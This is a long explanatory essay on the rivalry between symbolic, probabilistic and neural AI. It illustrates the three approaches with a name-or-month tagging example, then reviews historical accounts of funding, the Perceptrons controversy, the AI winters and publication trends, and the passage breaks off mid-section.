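# Symbolic, neural and probabilistic AI: their rivalry, and why probabilistic models persist alongside deep learning

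## Symbolic, probabilistic and neural AI: the three approaches

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has three main traditions. Symbolic AI builds systems from symbols, rules, logic and search that people specify explicitly. Probabilistic AI represents uncertainty as probabilities, usually estimated from data, and computes with them. Neural AI, also called connectionism, trains neural networks, models made of many simple weighted units that learn their weights from examples. Symbolic work dominated the field from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s. Statistical methods then displaced much of it, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, displaced most of the rest after 2012. Some probabilistic models are still used, often with a neural network supplying their numbers.

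### Is "May" a name or a month?

A small problem shows how the approaches differ. A program scans a news article and must label each "May" as a person or a month. In the lecture slides *Named Entity Extraction*, Neumann lists this ambiguity among the basic problems of named entity recognition, the task of finding names, places and dates in text. A dictionary can't settle it, since "May" is both a name and a month, so the program has to use the neighbouring words.

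In the symbolic approach, a programmer writes explicit rules for making a decision. For example, a program might label "May" a person if the word before it is a title such as "Mr." or "Dr.", and a month if the word before it is "in" or the next item is a number. A person can read every part of this program, and none of it is arithmetic. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, described the general form of such systems in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), expressions made of symbols, and processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. They proposed that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By this they meant that anything with general intelligence would prove on analysis to be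 a symbol system, and that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. They offered this as an empirical hypothesis and allowed that it could be false.

The rules for "May" soon need exceptions. "She confided in May" breaks the rule about "in", and "May, 24, won the race" breaks the rule about numbers unless the program also checks for a comma. Neumann gives "Mr. Ten-Percent" as a counterexample to the title rule. The usual remedy is to add more rules in a careful order. GATE's *Named-Entity State Machine Patterns* describes a text-processing toolkit's default name finder, which runs eighteen hand-written grammar files in sequence. One of them mainly handles expressions such as "16th Jan", which an earlier grammar may have tagged as a person. The developers concede that contexts that reveal a person's name are hard to find by hand and often differ between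 subject areas.

In the probabilistic approach, someone labels examples and the program counts. Suppose an annotator has gone through 1,000 occurrences of "May", with these (invented) results:

| Occurrences of "May" | Month | Person |
|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 300 |
| After "in" | 280 | 15 |
| Before a number | 210 | 3 |
| After a title | 0 | 60 |

The estimated probability that "May" after "in" is a month is 280/(280 + 15), or 0.95. "She confided in May" is now one of the 15 exceptions instead of a broken rule. After a title such as "Dr.", the raw estimate is 0/60, which would rule out the month entirely on the basis of sixty examples. The standard fix, which Murphy describes in *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks*, is to add one imaginary example of each kind, so the estimate becomes (0 + 1)/(60 + 2), or about 0.016.

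A neural network computes its answer using weights. The simplest has a single unit. Each clue is an input, 1 if present and 0 if absent. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts s to a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the weights are −5 for a title, 2.5 for "in" and 3.7 for a following number, "Mr. May" scores −5, which becomes 0.007, so "May" is almost certainly a person. "In May" scores 2.5, which becomes 0.92.

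In practice, a network learns its weights from labelled examples. It starts with arbitrary weights and, after each example, shifts them slightly in whatever direction would have reduced the error. In the earlier example, "She confided in May", the right output is 0 and the network gives 0.92. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on "in" drops by 0.1 × 0.92, from 2.5 to about 2.41. If "confided" is an input too, its weight drops from 0 to about −0.09, and after enough similar sentences it will outweigh "in". Deep networks stack many layers of such units and learn their own clues from the raw words, so nobody has to list them beforehand.

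The ranking of the approaches on real text has changed over time. Neumann reports a contest in finding names in English news text, in which IdentiFinder, a statistical system from the late 1990s, scored 94.9% and the best hand-written rules scored 96.4%. The score, called the F-measure, averages the share of true names that a system finds and the share of its labels that are right. IdentiFinder's score fell below 90% when it had fewer than 100,000 words of labelled text to learn from.

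A more recent comparison, Latifi's *Is 'Hope' a Person or an Idea?* (2025), tested six systems on a passage written to include names that are easy to misread, such as "April Blake" and "Justice Hope". spaCy, a widely used language-processing library, scored 0.47 on person names because it missed about two thirds of them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a large language model given only a short instruction and an example, scored 0.96. The passage has 119 words and punctuation marks, and Latifi treats the differences as directional only. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so the test mainly illustrates how a network trained on general text can pick up context that nobody wrote into a rule.

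### Probabilistic graphical models

Counting gets harder as clues multiply. Take three yes/no variables: L (is this "May" a month?), A (is the word before it "in"?) and B (is the next item a number?). A full table of their joint probabilities has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries. Since the entries must add up to 1, seven of them are free. Now assume that once L is known, A and B carry no further information about each other. The joint distribution then splits into a product:

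P(L, A, B) = P(L) × P(A | L) × P(B | L)

Here P(A | L) means the probability of A given L. The product needs five numbers, all of which come from the invented counts: 0.7 for a month, 0.4 and 0.05 for "in" given a month and given a person, and 0.3 and 0.01 for a following number given a month and given a person. That is only two fewer than the full table needs, but with twenty clues the full table needs 2,097,151 numbers and the product needs 41.

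A probabilistic graphical model is a joint distribution written as a product of small pieces like this, together with a graph that shows which variables each piece links. In a Bayesian network, the version with arrows, each piece is the probability of one variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Koller, Friedman and colleagues (2007), in *Graphical Models in a Nutshell*, give the general formula as

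P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × … × P(Xn | parents of Xn)

and illustrate it with five yes/no medical variables. Pneumonia and tuberculosis can each cause lung infiltrates, the infiltrates may show on an X-ray, and a sputum test bears on tuberculosis alone. The network needs ten numbers where the full table needs 31. In the version without arrows the pieces can be any non-negative functions, and the model divides their product by a constant so that the probabilities sum to 1. Hidden Markov models (which describe sequences with an unseen state at each step), conditional random fields (which score a whole set of labels at once) and factor graphs (which draw the pieces themselves as nodes) all belong to this family.

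A program can use such a model to answer more than one question. For "in May 1997", the month reading gets 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.084 and the person reading gets 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00015. Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the month reading a probability of 0.998. If a smudge hides the word before "May", the program adds up the cases with and without "in", the factor for that word drops out, and the probability becomes 0.21/(0.21 + 0.003), or 0.986. The same five numbers can also be used to predict how often a month will follow "in". Murphy calls reasoning from effects to causes "diagnosis" and reasoning from causes to effects "prediction", and the same network can be used for both. Computing unseen variables from observed ones in this way is called inference.

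The simplifying assumption can be wrong. "In May" often comes before a year, so the two clues carry information about each other even when "May" is known to be the month. A model that treats them as independent will count some of its evidence twice and be overconfident. Inference can also require a lot of computation. When many variables depend on one another, the work needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster of variables the algorithm has to handle together, and programs then use approximations.

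### Where the labels overlap

The five numbers of the May model amount to a neural network. Seeing "in" multiplies the odds of a month by 0.4/0.05, and not seeing it multiplies them by 0.6/0.95. A number after "May" works the same way. Multiplying odds is the same as adding logarithms, so the calculation becomes a weighted sum: 0.04, plus 2.54 if "in" is present, plus 3.75 if a number follows. Rounded, those are the weights of the single unit above. A one-unit network with the exact values gives the same probability as the graphical model for every input, and differs only in where its numbers come from. Training would probably settle on other weights, because it does not assume that the clues are independent and can discount clues that tend to come together. Statisticians call the one-unit network logistic regression.

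A neural network can also supply any part of a graphical model, in place of a table of counts. Murphy mentions a variant of the hidden Markov model in which a neural network supplies the probability of the next state. A system in which a probabilistic model combines scores or features from a neural network is called a hybrid model.

Rules also combine easily with statistics. Mikheev, Moens and Grover (1999), in *Named Entity Recognition without Gazetteers*, describe a name finder that they entered in a 1998 competition on newspaper articles. Hand-written rules first labelled only near-certain cases, such as a name after "Mr." or before an age. These rules alone found 40% of the person names, and 99% of their labels were correct. The program then searched for shortened forms of those names and used a statistical model, from the same family as logistic regression, to choose which to accept.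 That step raised the share found to 80% with no loss of accuracy. After three more steps, some with looser rules, the program had found 95% of the person names, and 97% of its labels were correct.

The labels also vary by author. Neumann classes neural networks as "statistical" methods, alongside hidden Markov models. The "traditional" tools in Latifi's comparison include Stanza, a deep-learning system.

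Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, placed the main division elsewhere, between those who described intelligence with continuous variables and those who described it with programs and symbols. The first group included people working on both networks and probabilistic systems. It ended up in electrical engineering departments, and the second group in computer science departments. In 1971 the second International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence resolved to accept no more papers purely on pattern recognition, the first group's main subject. Newell warned readers that this was a partisan's account, which is a reason for caution about the motives it assigns, but less so about which departments people worked in.

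Three leaders of deep learning, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, also count two camps. In a passage that the logician Jeremy Avigad quotes in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025), they contrast a "logic-inspired" paradigm with a "brain-inspired" one and do not treat probabilistic AI as a separate paradigm.

The rivalry between statistical and neural AI is as much between communities as between kinds of mathematics, but the two sides do disagree about how much to assume before seeing the data. The builder of a graphical model specifies in advance which variables depend on which, and gets a model whose parameters can each be interpreted and which can still draw conclusions when some evidence is missing. The builder of a deep network leaves most of that structure to training, and so does not have to guess it correctly. Someone with plenty of labelled text and a single question to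 answer will often prefer a deep network. A graphical model can look better when data are scarce or the causes are well understood.

### A short chronology

- 1943: Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts publish a model of the brain as a network of simple threshold units that can compute logical functions.
- 1956: The Dartmouth summer workshop launches AI as a research field, and Simon presents the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems in logic.
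- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt publishes the perceptron, a network that learns to recognise patterns.
- 1969: Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* sets out the limits of simple networks, and funding and attention move further towards symbols.
- 1986: David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularise backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers.
- 1988: Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* gives Bayesian networks their standard treatment.
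- 1997: IBM's Deep Blue beats the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, a victory that Avigad credits to symbolic AI.
- 2012: AlexNet, a deep network, beats every rival at classifying images on the ImageNet benchmark by a wide margin.
- 2020: OpenAI releases GPT-3, a large language model that handles many language tasks from a written prompt.
- 2024: DeepMind's AlphaProof, a learning system that works inside the symbolic proof checker Lean, solves three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
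- 2025: Language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solve five of the six problems of that year's Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a symbolic proof checker.

### Kinds of evidence

Explaining why one approach gave way to another takes more than a list of dates, and each kind of evidence that might help has limits. Archives and interviews can show what people believed and who paid for the work, though the people interviewed usually took a side. Counts of publications and citations can date a rise or fall to within a few years, but they depend on the words authors chose for their titles, and the meanings of "statistical" and "neural" vary. A proof can establish what a class of models can or cannot compute, but it is easily misapplied to models outside that class. Experiments on shared data come closest to a fair comparison, at least for a particular task,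 year and amount of training text. Deployed systems show what engineers find worth the cost of running, but an old method may also survive because it is inconvenient to replace. Surveys record researchers' expectations about which approach will win, and these have often been wrong.

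## Archives and interviews: how symbolic AI came to dominate and lost its hold

A handful of historians and sociologists have studied the extensive testimony left by the people who built symbolic AI and the people they pushed aside. They mostly agree on what happened but disagree about why. By the mid-1960s a few American laboratories had made symbols and search the core of AI, and neural network research was losing people and money. In the late 1980s the symbolic programme lost much of its funding and prestige.

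Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) gives the fullest account of the earlier period. For this Edinburgh doctoral thesis, he travelled to the United States in autumn 1989, interviewed people from both camps and collected more testimony by letter. In his framework, which comes from the sociology of science, researchers can always read a result in more than one way, so a dispute ends only when one side has money, machines and supporters that the other can't match. Sociologists call that ending "closure". Olazaran argues that the dispute over neural networks closed against them in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. He also holds that technical superiority can't explain closure, because the dispute itself decides which side counts as superior. He starts from this assumption, and some of his own interviews are hard to reconcile with it.

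In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) examine how AI researchers judged their field's progress from 1956 to 2021. They interviewed 45 people and used the Stanford papers of Edward Feigenbaum, the main promoter of expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) tell a longer social history in *Neurons Spike Back*. In their account, deep learning researchers used large datasets and computing power to revive the learning machines of cybernetics, the postwar study of control in animals and machines. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes several parts of the familiar account of AI's history in a series of magazine columns.

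### Four founders and one sponsor

Haigh's *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) traces the name "artificial intelligence" to a proposal that John McCarthy wrote in 1955 for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal listed "neuron nets" as a topic, and Marvin Minsky owed his invitation to his early work on them. But the four participants who went on to shape the field, McCarthy, Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, all came to favour symbolic methods. They founded the leading laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and were four of the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

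Military money made their shared preference dominant. The US government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran its computing office from 1962, believed in funding people rather than projects. Koch and Peterson report that MIT received $2.2 million in 1963, much of it for Minsky, and that grants of two to three million dollars then went every year to the leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Haigh adds in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023) that ARPA held no formal competition for this money and asked for no specific results. Licklider had taught at MIT before joining ARPA and later returned to run the ARPA-funded project that housed Minsky's group. Haigh finds this too cosy by modern standards, but he credits the office with early work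 on computer graphics and the internet.

Feigenbaum, who benefited from the system, described it in 1989. Twenty or thirty grant holders would spend a few days talking science and helping ARPA's staff plan the next year or two. He conceded that outsiders saw an in-group, and that a student of Newell, Simon or Minsky belonged to it automatically. Koch and Peterson also draw on a history that DARPA commissioned. According to that history, programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to judge the work they funded, and the grant holders avoided embarrassing one another in front of them. The managers therefore judged the work by how nervous a speaker looked and whether the audience was paying attention.

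Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, was funded mainly and perhaps only by the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, an official there, told Olazaran that his office had forty or fifty thousand dollars to offer, while ARPA had hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff thought that Rosenblatt failed to attract ARPA because he was proposing science without a large practical pay-off. Another official, Marshall Yovits, recalled that Rosenblatt had joined some sort of peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. Neither man was sure that more money would have helped. Yovits thought that a large perceptron would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

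The founders of symbolic AI also had a research programme that was easy to teach. If intelligence consists of operations on symbols, as Newell and Simon proposed in their physical symbol system hypothesis, a student can pick a task such as proving theorems, write down the possible states and permitted moves, add rules of thumb to narrow the search, and end up with a program to demonstrate. The hypothesis covered human minds too, so the same program could count as psychology. Newell and Simon supported it partly with working programs and partly with the absence of any specific competing hypothesis. Olazaran points out that the second argument depended on the decline of neural networks, which had been the competitor.

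Students, meanwhile, heard less and less about neural networks. Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman left them out of *Computers and Thought* (1963), the main collection of early AI papers, because progress on them was "barely discernible". In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, whose eight authors all held degrees from MIT or Stanford. The most widely used, by Patrick Winston, never mentions neural networks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismisses them in two sentences. These books are some of the best evidence for how symbolic AI dominated, because they don't depend on anybody's memory.

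### Did *Perceptrons* kill neural networks?

In the usual story, perceptron research was thriving until 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what perceptrons could not do, and money and interest vanished. Koch and Peterson repeat a version of this, describing neural networks as dead for decades after the book. Minsky told the story too, saying in a 1981 magazine profile that researchers had published several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book "put a stop to those".

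In July 1958 the Navy presented Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron at a press conference in Washington, and the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a computer that would walk, talk, see and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt later complained that the reporters had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". The program he had demonstrated learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and got 97 of 100 trials right. It responded to how far patterns overlapped, and Olazaran notes that it could not have told squares from triangles placed at random on either side. Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt, argued with him at conferences for several years, and around 1963 he and Papert began working out the perceptron's limits mathematically.

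The resulting book concerned networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to more layers would be "sterile", and they called for research to confirm or reject it. Many readers took the book as a verdict on all neural networks.

Most of the people who could have answered it had already left neural network research. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had built networks with one adjustable layer. He told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a way to train two. In the mid-1960s he moved to adaptive antennas and filters, where his learning rule worked very well. Engineers later used it to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

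Across town at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen's group hit the same obstacle with a machine called Minos, and its funding ran out in about 1966. The group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach its members Lisp, the programming language of symbolic AI. It then won ARPA money for Shakey, a robot that planned its movements using a symbolic model of its surroundings. When *Perceptrons* came out, Rosen's group was already working on symbolic AI, the approach Minsky favored.

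Rosenblatt carried on, planning a perceptron called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to get larger grants well before the book appeared. A colleague at Cornell University blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that restricted its research money to work with direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. By then his collaborator David Block had published a reply to the book. Block objected that no perceptron enthusiast would regard the single-layer machine as typical and that the potential of other perceptrons was mostly unexplored, but he changed few minds.

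These limits were already known. A 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins had shown why single-layer networks were not enough, using their simplest failure, on the "exclusive or" function (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). In 1962, Rosenblatt had published a list of fifteen open problems, including how to train additional layers and how to separate a figure from its background.

This doesn't entirely clear Minsky and Papert of blame. Their book came out in 1969, too late to have driven people out in 1965, but its arguments had been circulating for years, and Minsky had published some of them in 1961. He had also consulted for SRI, and Rosen remembered that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". When Rosen's group proposed the robot, it needed eighteen months to two years to persuade ARPA, partly because some of the people it had to convince disliked perceptrons. Stephen Grossberg,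 who worked on neural networks while teaching at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later recalled indifference and political hostility from both men.

In *One AI or Many?* (1988), written after neural networks had revived, Papert recasts the standard story as Snow White, with himself and Minsky as the huntsmen whom symbolic AI sent to kill its sister, neural networks, so that it could keep ARPA's money. The heart they brought back was a pig's, he writes, meaning that their book *Perceptrons* had proved much less than people thought. He admits to "some hostility" and says that part of the motive was to stop neural networks from absorbing funds. But he insists that he and Minsky wanted to find out which tasks suited which machines, and that more than half of the book reports things perceptrons can do. In his view, the wider field turned this into a general condemnation because both symbolic and neural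 researchers were looking for one universal mechanism of intelligence.

As Olazaran observes, Papert had a stake in this reading by 1988, but his admission of hostility is more believable because it was awkward to make. The book's hedged wording about deeper networks partly supports him. He suspected that the new networks rested on toy problems and would perform badly when researchers scaled them up, but scaling them up is how they later succeeded.

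The evidence suggests that *Perceptrons* played a smaller part in the decline of neural networks than is usually claimed. Unsolved technical problems and shrinking grants had driven most researchers out of the field before the book appeared in 1969, and it then gave computer scientists a respectable reason not to return. Newell dated the separation of symbolic AI from its rivals to about 1965 but could not name an event that marked it. Olazaran suggests that neural networks went through a crisis, but research continued through the 1970s, much of it in Europe and Japan and closer to neuroscience and psychology than to AI. His later article, *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), argues that the field's official history of the debate served to legitimise symbolic AI, and that researchers rewrote it when neural networks returned.

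### The Lighthill report and the first "winter"

Writers on AI often describe the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", when sponsors lost confidence and cut funding. They usually blame a 1973 report by the British mathematician Sir James Lighthill. The Science Research Council, which funded university science in Britain, commissioned it. Lighthill sorted AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and work on robots that was meant to join the two. He supported the first two and argued against the third.

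Olazaran notes that Lighthill gave brain modelling, which included work on neural networks, as much attention as symbolic AI, so his report was not a judgement between the two. Haigh, drawing on the historian Jon Agar, says that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Michie's robotics work did suffer. Whether the report also caused cuts abroad is much less clear, because the United States was already changing how it paid for research. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct link to military needs. Rosenblatt had faced the same kind of pressure, and now symbolic laboratories faced it too.

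Haigh goes further and denies that there was a general winter in the 1970s. He found that membership of SIGART, the AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), nearly tripled in what were supposedly the worst years, from 1,241 when the Lighthill report appeared to about 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978. He thinks the legend arose because any slowdown hit the best-known laboratories hardest, and people from those laboratories wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches.

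Membership of a society measures interest and can't show how much grant money was available, but it is hard to reconcile with a collapse of the field. The accounts also conflict over who suffered. Koch and Peterson hold that DARPA protected its favoured researchers through these years. DARPA's staff thought the researchers explained the military value of their work so poorly that the staff wrote the justifications themselves. Haigh holds that the favoured researchers' laboratories were the ones that suffered. ARPA's cut to SRI's funding for Shakey in the 1970s supports Haigh's view, but SRI was never as secure as MIT or Stanford.

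### Expert systems and funding by test score

Nobody seriously disputes that there was a second AI winter. In the early 1980s companies rushed to buy expert systems, and Japan announced a large programme to build computers for AI. Feigenbaum campaigned for a national response from the United States. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and Koch and Peterson put the agency's investment at $1 billion. The initiative's planners assumed that existing symbolic methods would be ready for the battlefield once computers were faster.

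At a 1984 conference panel on "The Dark Ages of AI", Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military vehicles failed to drive themselves, the Japanese programme went nowhere, the start-ups all failed, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. Haigh writes that by the end of the decade, events were largely following this scenario. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and Reagan-era budget cuts added to the retreat.

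Upkeep caused much of the commercial damage. Firms that had bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain its rules. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, the industry's showcase, had 59 technical staff looking after its internal systems, and few other companies could afford that. The damage also spread to universities. Senator argues in *Implications for AI Research* that busts of this kind hurt research funding as well as commercial investment.

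Haigh argues that even this winter was limited. He has found no evidence that universities dropped AI courses, and the ACM's 1991 model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten areas that every computer science student should cover. In South Korea, funding and publications kept rising. Some companies kept their rule-based systems but stopped calling them AI.

The most important change for the statistical approach was in how DARPA chose what to fund. Speech recognition had been short of American money since 1969, when John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes to turn water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with only a small budget, proposed a way to show immediately what the money was buying. In Koch and Peterson's reconstruction, DARPA picked a task, such as transcribing recorded speech, and a single measure of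 success, such as the share of words a program got right. Teams built systems and ran them on recordings they had not seen before. The team with the best score won the grant, and every team had to explain its methods to the others. This began benchmark funding. One researcher complained that it was like being back in first grade, but the teams took part because money was scarce.

Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based program from Carnegie Mellon and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. The statistical system won narrowly, and won more clearly against more competitors the next year.

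Before the contests, symbolic AI programs could become famous without rigorous testing. Terry Winograd's 1971 program SHRDLU was celebrated for a conversation in fluent English about a table of toy blocks, which textbooks reprinted for decades. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the conversation and that the program had never worked reliably even on blocks. No sponsor had required a test on fresh questions. Koch and Peterson think that this lack of measurement explains much of symbolic AI's history. Researchers could not agree on what intelligence was, McCarthy and Minsky drifted into what McCarthy called "separate empires", and each group promoted its own demonstrations because there was no way to settle which was best. McCarthy publicly called for stricter evaluation in 1984, but by then the expert-system boom was well under way.

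The statistical approach began before benchmark funding rewarded it. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the speech group that Fred Jelinek led at IBM from the 1970s. The group trained hidden Markov models on any text it could find, including 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed up for an antitrust case. By 1984 its system could handle a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took a whole night to process each sentence. IBM funded the work for its own commercial reasons and did not regard it as AI. DARPA's contests then let outsiders compare such systems with rule-based ones.

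At about the same time, Judea Pearl was making a separate argument for probability within AI. Some expert systems had used arbitrary rules to compute confidence scores for their conclusions, and Pearl's Bayesian networks replaced these scores with proper probabilities. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, the standard one from 1995 onwards, gave such methods special attention. Neural networks returned mostly outside the old centres, among psychologists and engineers.

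### From benchmarks to "monoculture"

Koch and Peterson extend the argument to deep learning. In the 1990s and 2000s, they say, benchmarks let several approaches flourish, including Bayesian networks, decision trees and neural networks, because any method that scored well deserved attention and none was far ahead. Journal reviewers still cared about other things, such as how much data a method needed or whether anyone could understand its answers.

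After the AlexNet result of 2012, scores rose with the size of the network and the amount of training data. The safest way to publish was to improve the current best system slightly. Large technology firms had the data and the chips, and became the field's most important sponsors. Koch and Peterson call the outcome a "monoculture", by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop. The monoculture is very productive, but it discourages work on models that are easier to explain or need less data and electricity. Their revised paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that reviewers can't easily judge a large network by reading about it, so they rely on its score, which creates a feedback loop that favours large networks.

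This account plausibly explains why probabilistic models lost attention while they were still useful. It is less convincing in claiming that deep learning won because it gained the most from data and computing power, and not through any major intellectual advance. AlexNet was close to a design that Yann LeCun had published in 1989, but the ability to improve steadily with scale is a technical merit that most other model families lacked. Benchmarks alone can't be the cause either, since Koch and Peterson report that they coexisted with a variety of approaches for more than twenty years.

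### Where the accounts clash

Olazaran attributes the fortunes of neural networks to rhetoric, money and institutions. Koch and Peterson attribute the failure of symbolic AI to a lack of evaluation. The engineers Olazaran interviewed mostly said their machines had stopped improving.

The engineers' explanation is strong for the 1960s. Rosenblatt, Widrow and Rosen's group all got stuck on training more than one layer, and Widrow knew this independently of Minsky. This counts against Olazaran's rule that technical merit can't explain the outcome. But the training problem doesn't explain why the field went from thinking that nobody could train these networks yet to thinking that nobody should try. The textbooks, the grants and the reception of *Perceptrons* help explain that change. Papert claimed that the influential demonstrations of the 1980s could easily have run on the computers of 1970.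 If he was right, the field mainly lacked a training method, and with more people it might have found or noticed one sooner. Practically useful networks would still have had to wait for larger datasets and faster machines.

The lack of evaluation works better as an explanation for the 1970s and 1980s. It can account for sponsors' long patience with symbolic AI, and for how quickly speech recognition changed once DARPA began scoring systems. It can't explain why ARPA preferred Minsky to Rosenblatt, since neither faced a common test. It also has little to do with the expert-system bust, because the companies that gave up on the software were judging it by their own costs.

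Interviews won't settle these questions, partly because memories are unreliable even about dates. Widrow linked his loss of enthusiasm to his colleague Marcian Hoff's departure for Intel in "about 1965 or 1966", but Intel did not exist until 1968. Widrow does seem to have changed direction before *Perceptrons* appeared, though his 1967 paper on adaptive antennas is better evidence of that than his memory. Minsky's recollections are harder to reconcile. In 1981 he credited the book with ending perceptron research, but he later told Olazaran that the perceptron project was "really dead" by the mid-1960s.

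The testimony also depends on when it was collected. Olazaran did his interviews in 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again and Widrow was a leading figure in the revival. Koch and Peterson talked to the officials who had introduced benchmark funding, who had reason to think it important. For the early decades, Koch and Peterson had to rely on the students of researchers who had died. Rosenblatt left little record of his reaction to *Perceptrons*, and Olazaran could not establish it.

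Written records have gaps too. Feigenbaum said that DARPA's staff added military justifications to his proposals, and that these never appeared in Stanford's copies. He said the only people outside the agency who saw them were students who later requested the files under the Freedom of Information Act. A historian who relied on Stanford's archive would therefore miss DARPA's recorded reasons for funding the work.

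## Publication and citation counts: when each approach rose and fell

A large set of papers lets researchers estimate when people took up or dropped an approach without relying on memories, which shift with fashion. The main studies agree fairly well on the order of events. Symbolic work lost ground from the late 1980s, probabilistic methods grew through the 1990s, and deep learning surged from 2013. It is harder to establish what happened to probabilistic models after 2013, because the answer depends on which words a researcher searches for and on whether the graph shows numbers of papers or shares of the total.

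### Symbolic and neural work since 1935

Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *La revanche des neurones*, the French version of *Neurons spike back*, cover the longest period. In February 2018 they ran two searches on Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications. One used symbolic terms, including "expert system", "theorem prover", "Lisp" and "Prolog", and returned 65,522 publications. The other used connectionist terms, including "perceptron", "convolutional neural network" and "deep learning", and returned 106,278. They then counted the cited publications in each group, period by period from 1935 to 2005, and plotted the ratio between the two counts. (They also divided each count by the total number of publications in the index, but dividing both by the same total leaves the ratio unchanged.)

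Connectionist work leads during the years of cybernetics. Symbolic work overtakes it in the early or mid-1960s (the article gives both dates) and stays ahead until the early 1990s. Connectionist work clearly leads again from the mid-1990s. The first crossover fits Newell's recollection that symbolic AI separated from its rivals in about 1965. The second comes a few years after the expert-system bust.

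The curve begins before most of the search terms existed, so it seems to use the publication dates of the cited works rather than those of the papers citing them. If so, a connectionist lead in 1995 means that later authors cited more neural than symbolic work from that year. Many of them wrote during the deep learning boom of the 2010s and had good reason to cite earlier neural work, so the boom may have enlarged the connectionist lead in the 1990s.

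The comparison also includes probabilistic work only by accident, because neither list of search terms contains "hidden Markov model", "Bayesian network" or "conditional random field". Some gets in through terms such as "Boltzmann machine", a connectionist name for a network that is also a graphical model without arrows. The curve can therefore show neural work overtaking symbolic work, but not that neural work led the field. Koch and Peterson describe neural networks as out of favour by the early 2000s, when researchers preferred Bayesian models and support vector machines (classifiers that put the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples). Neural networks could easily have been ahead of expert systems but behind both of those methods.

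Cardon and colleagues also mapped the 100 most cited authors in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", linking authors who were often cited together. A clustering algorithm divided the map in two. One cluster contains McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon. The other contains Hinton and LeCun, along with the statistician Leo Breiman and Vladimir Vapnik, who helped invent the support vector machine. Statistical and neural researchers were thus grouped together, roughly as Newell had grouped their predecessors.

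Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022) also tracked the decline of symbolic AI, using a different method. In *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, they took 257,000 papers published between 1990 and early 2022 from the open catalogue OpenAlex and grouped topics that tend to occur together. They rated each group by how closely its topics connect with one another and with the rest of the field. They rated the group around expert systems as declining in all seven periods of the study. However, they chose the papers by searching for "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" and "data science", and three of those four phrases favour the approaches that grew.

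### Probability enters computational linguistics

Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008), in *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, used a program to find groups of words that tend to appear in the same papers, instead of relying on lists of method names. They ran it on about 12,500 computational linguistics papers. The program describes each paper as a mixture of these groups, called "topics", perhaps 70% parsing and 30% probabilistic models. The technique, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), is itself a probabilistic graphical model.

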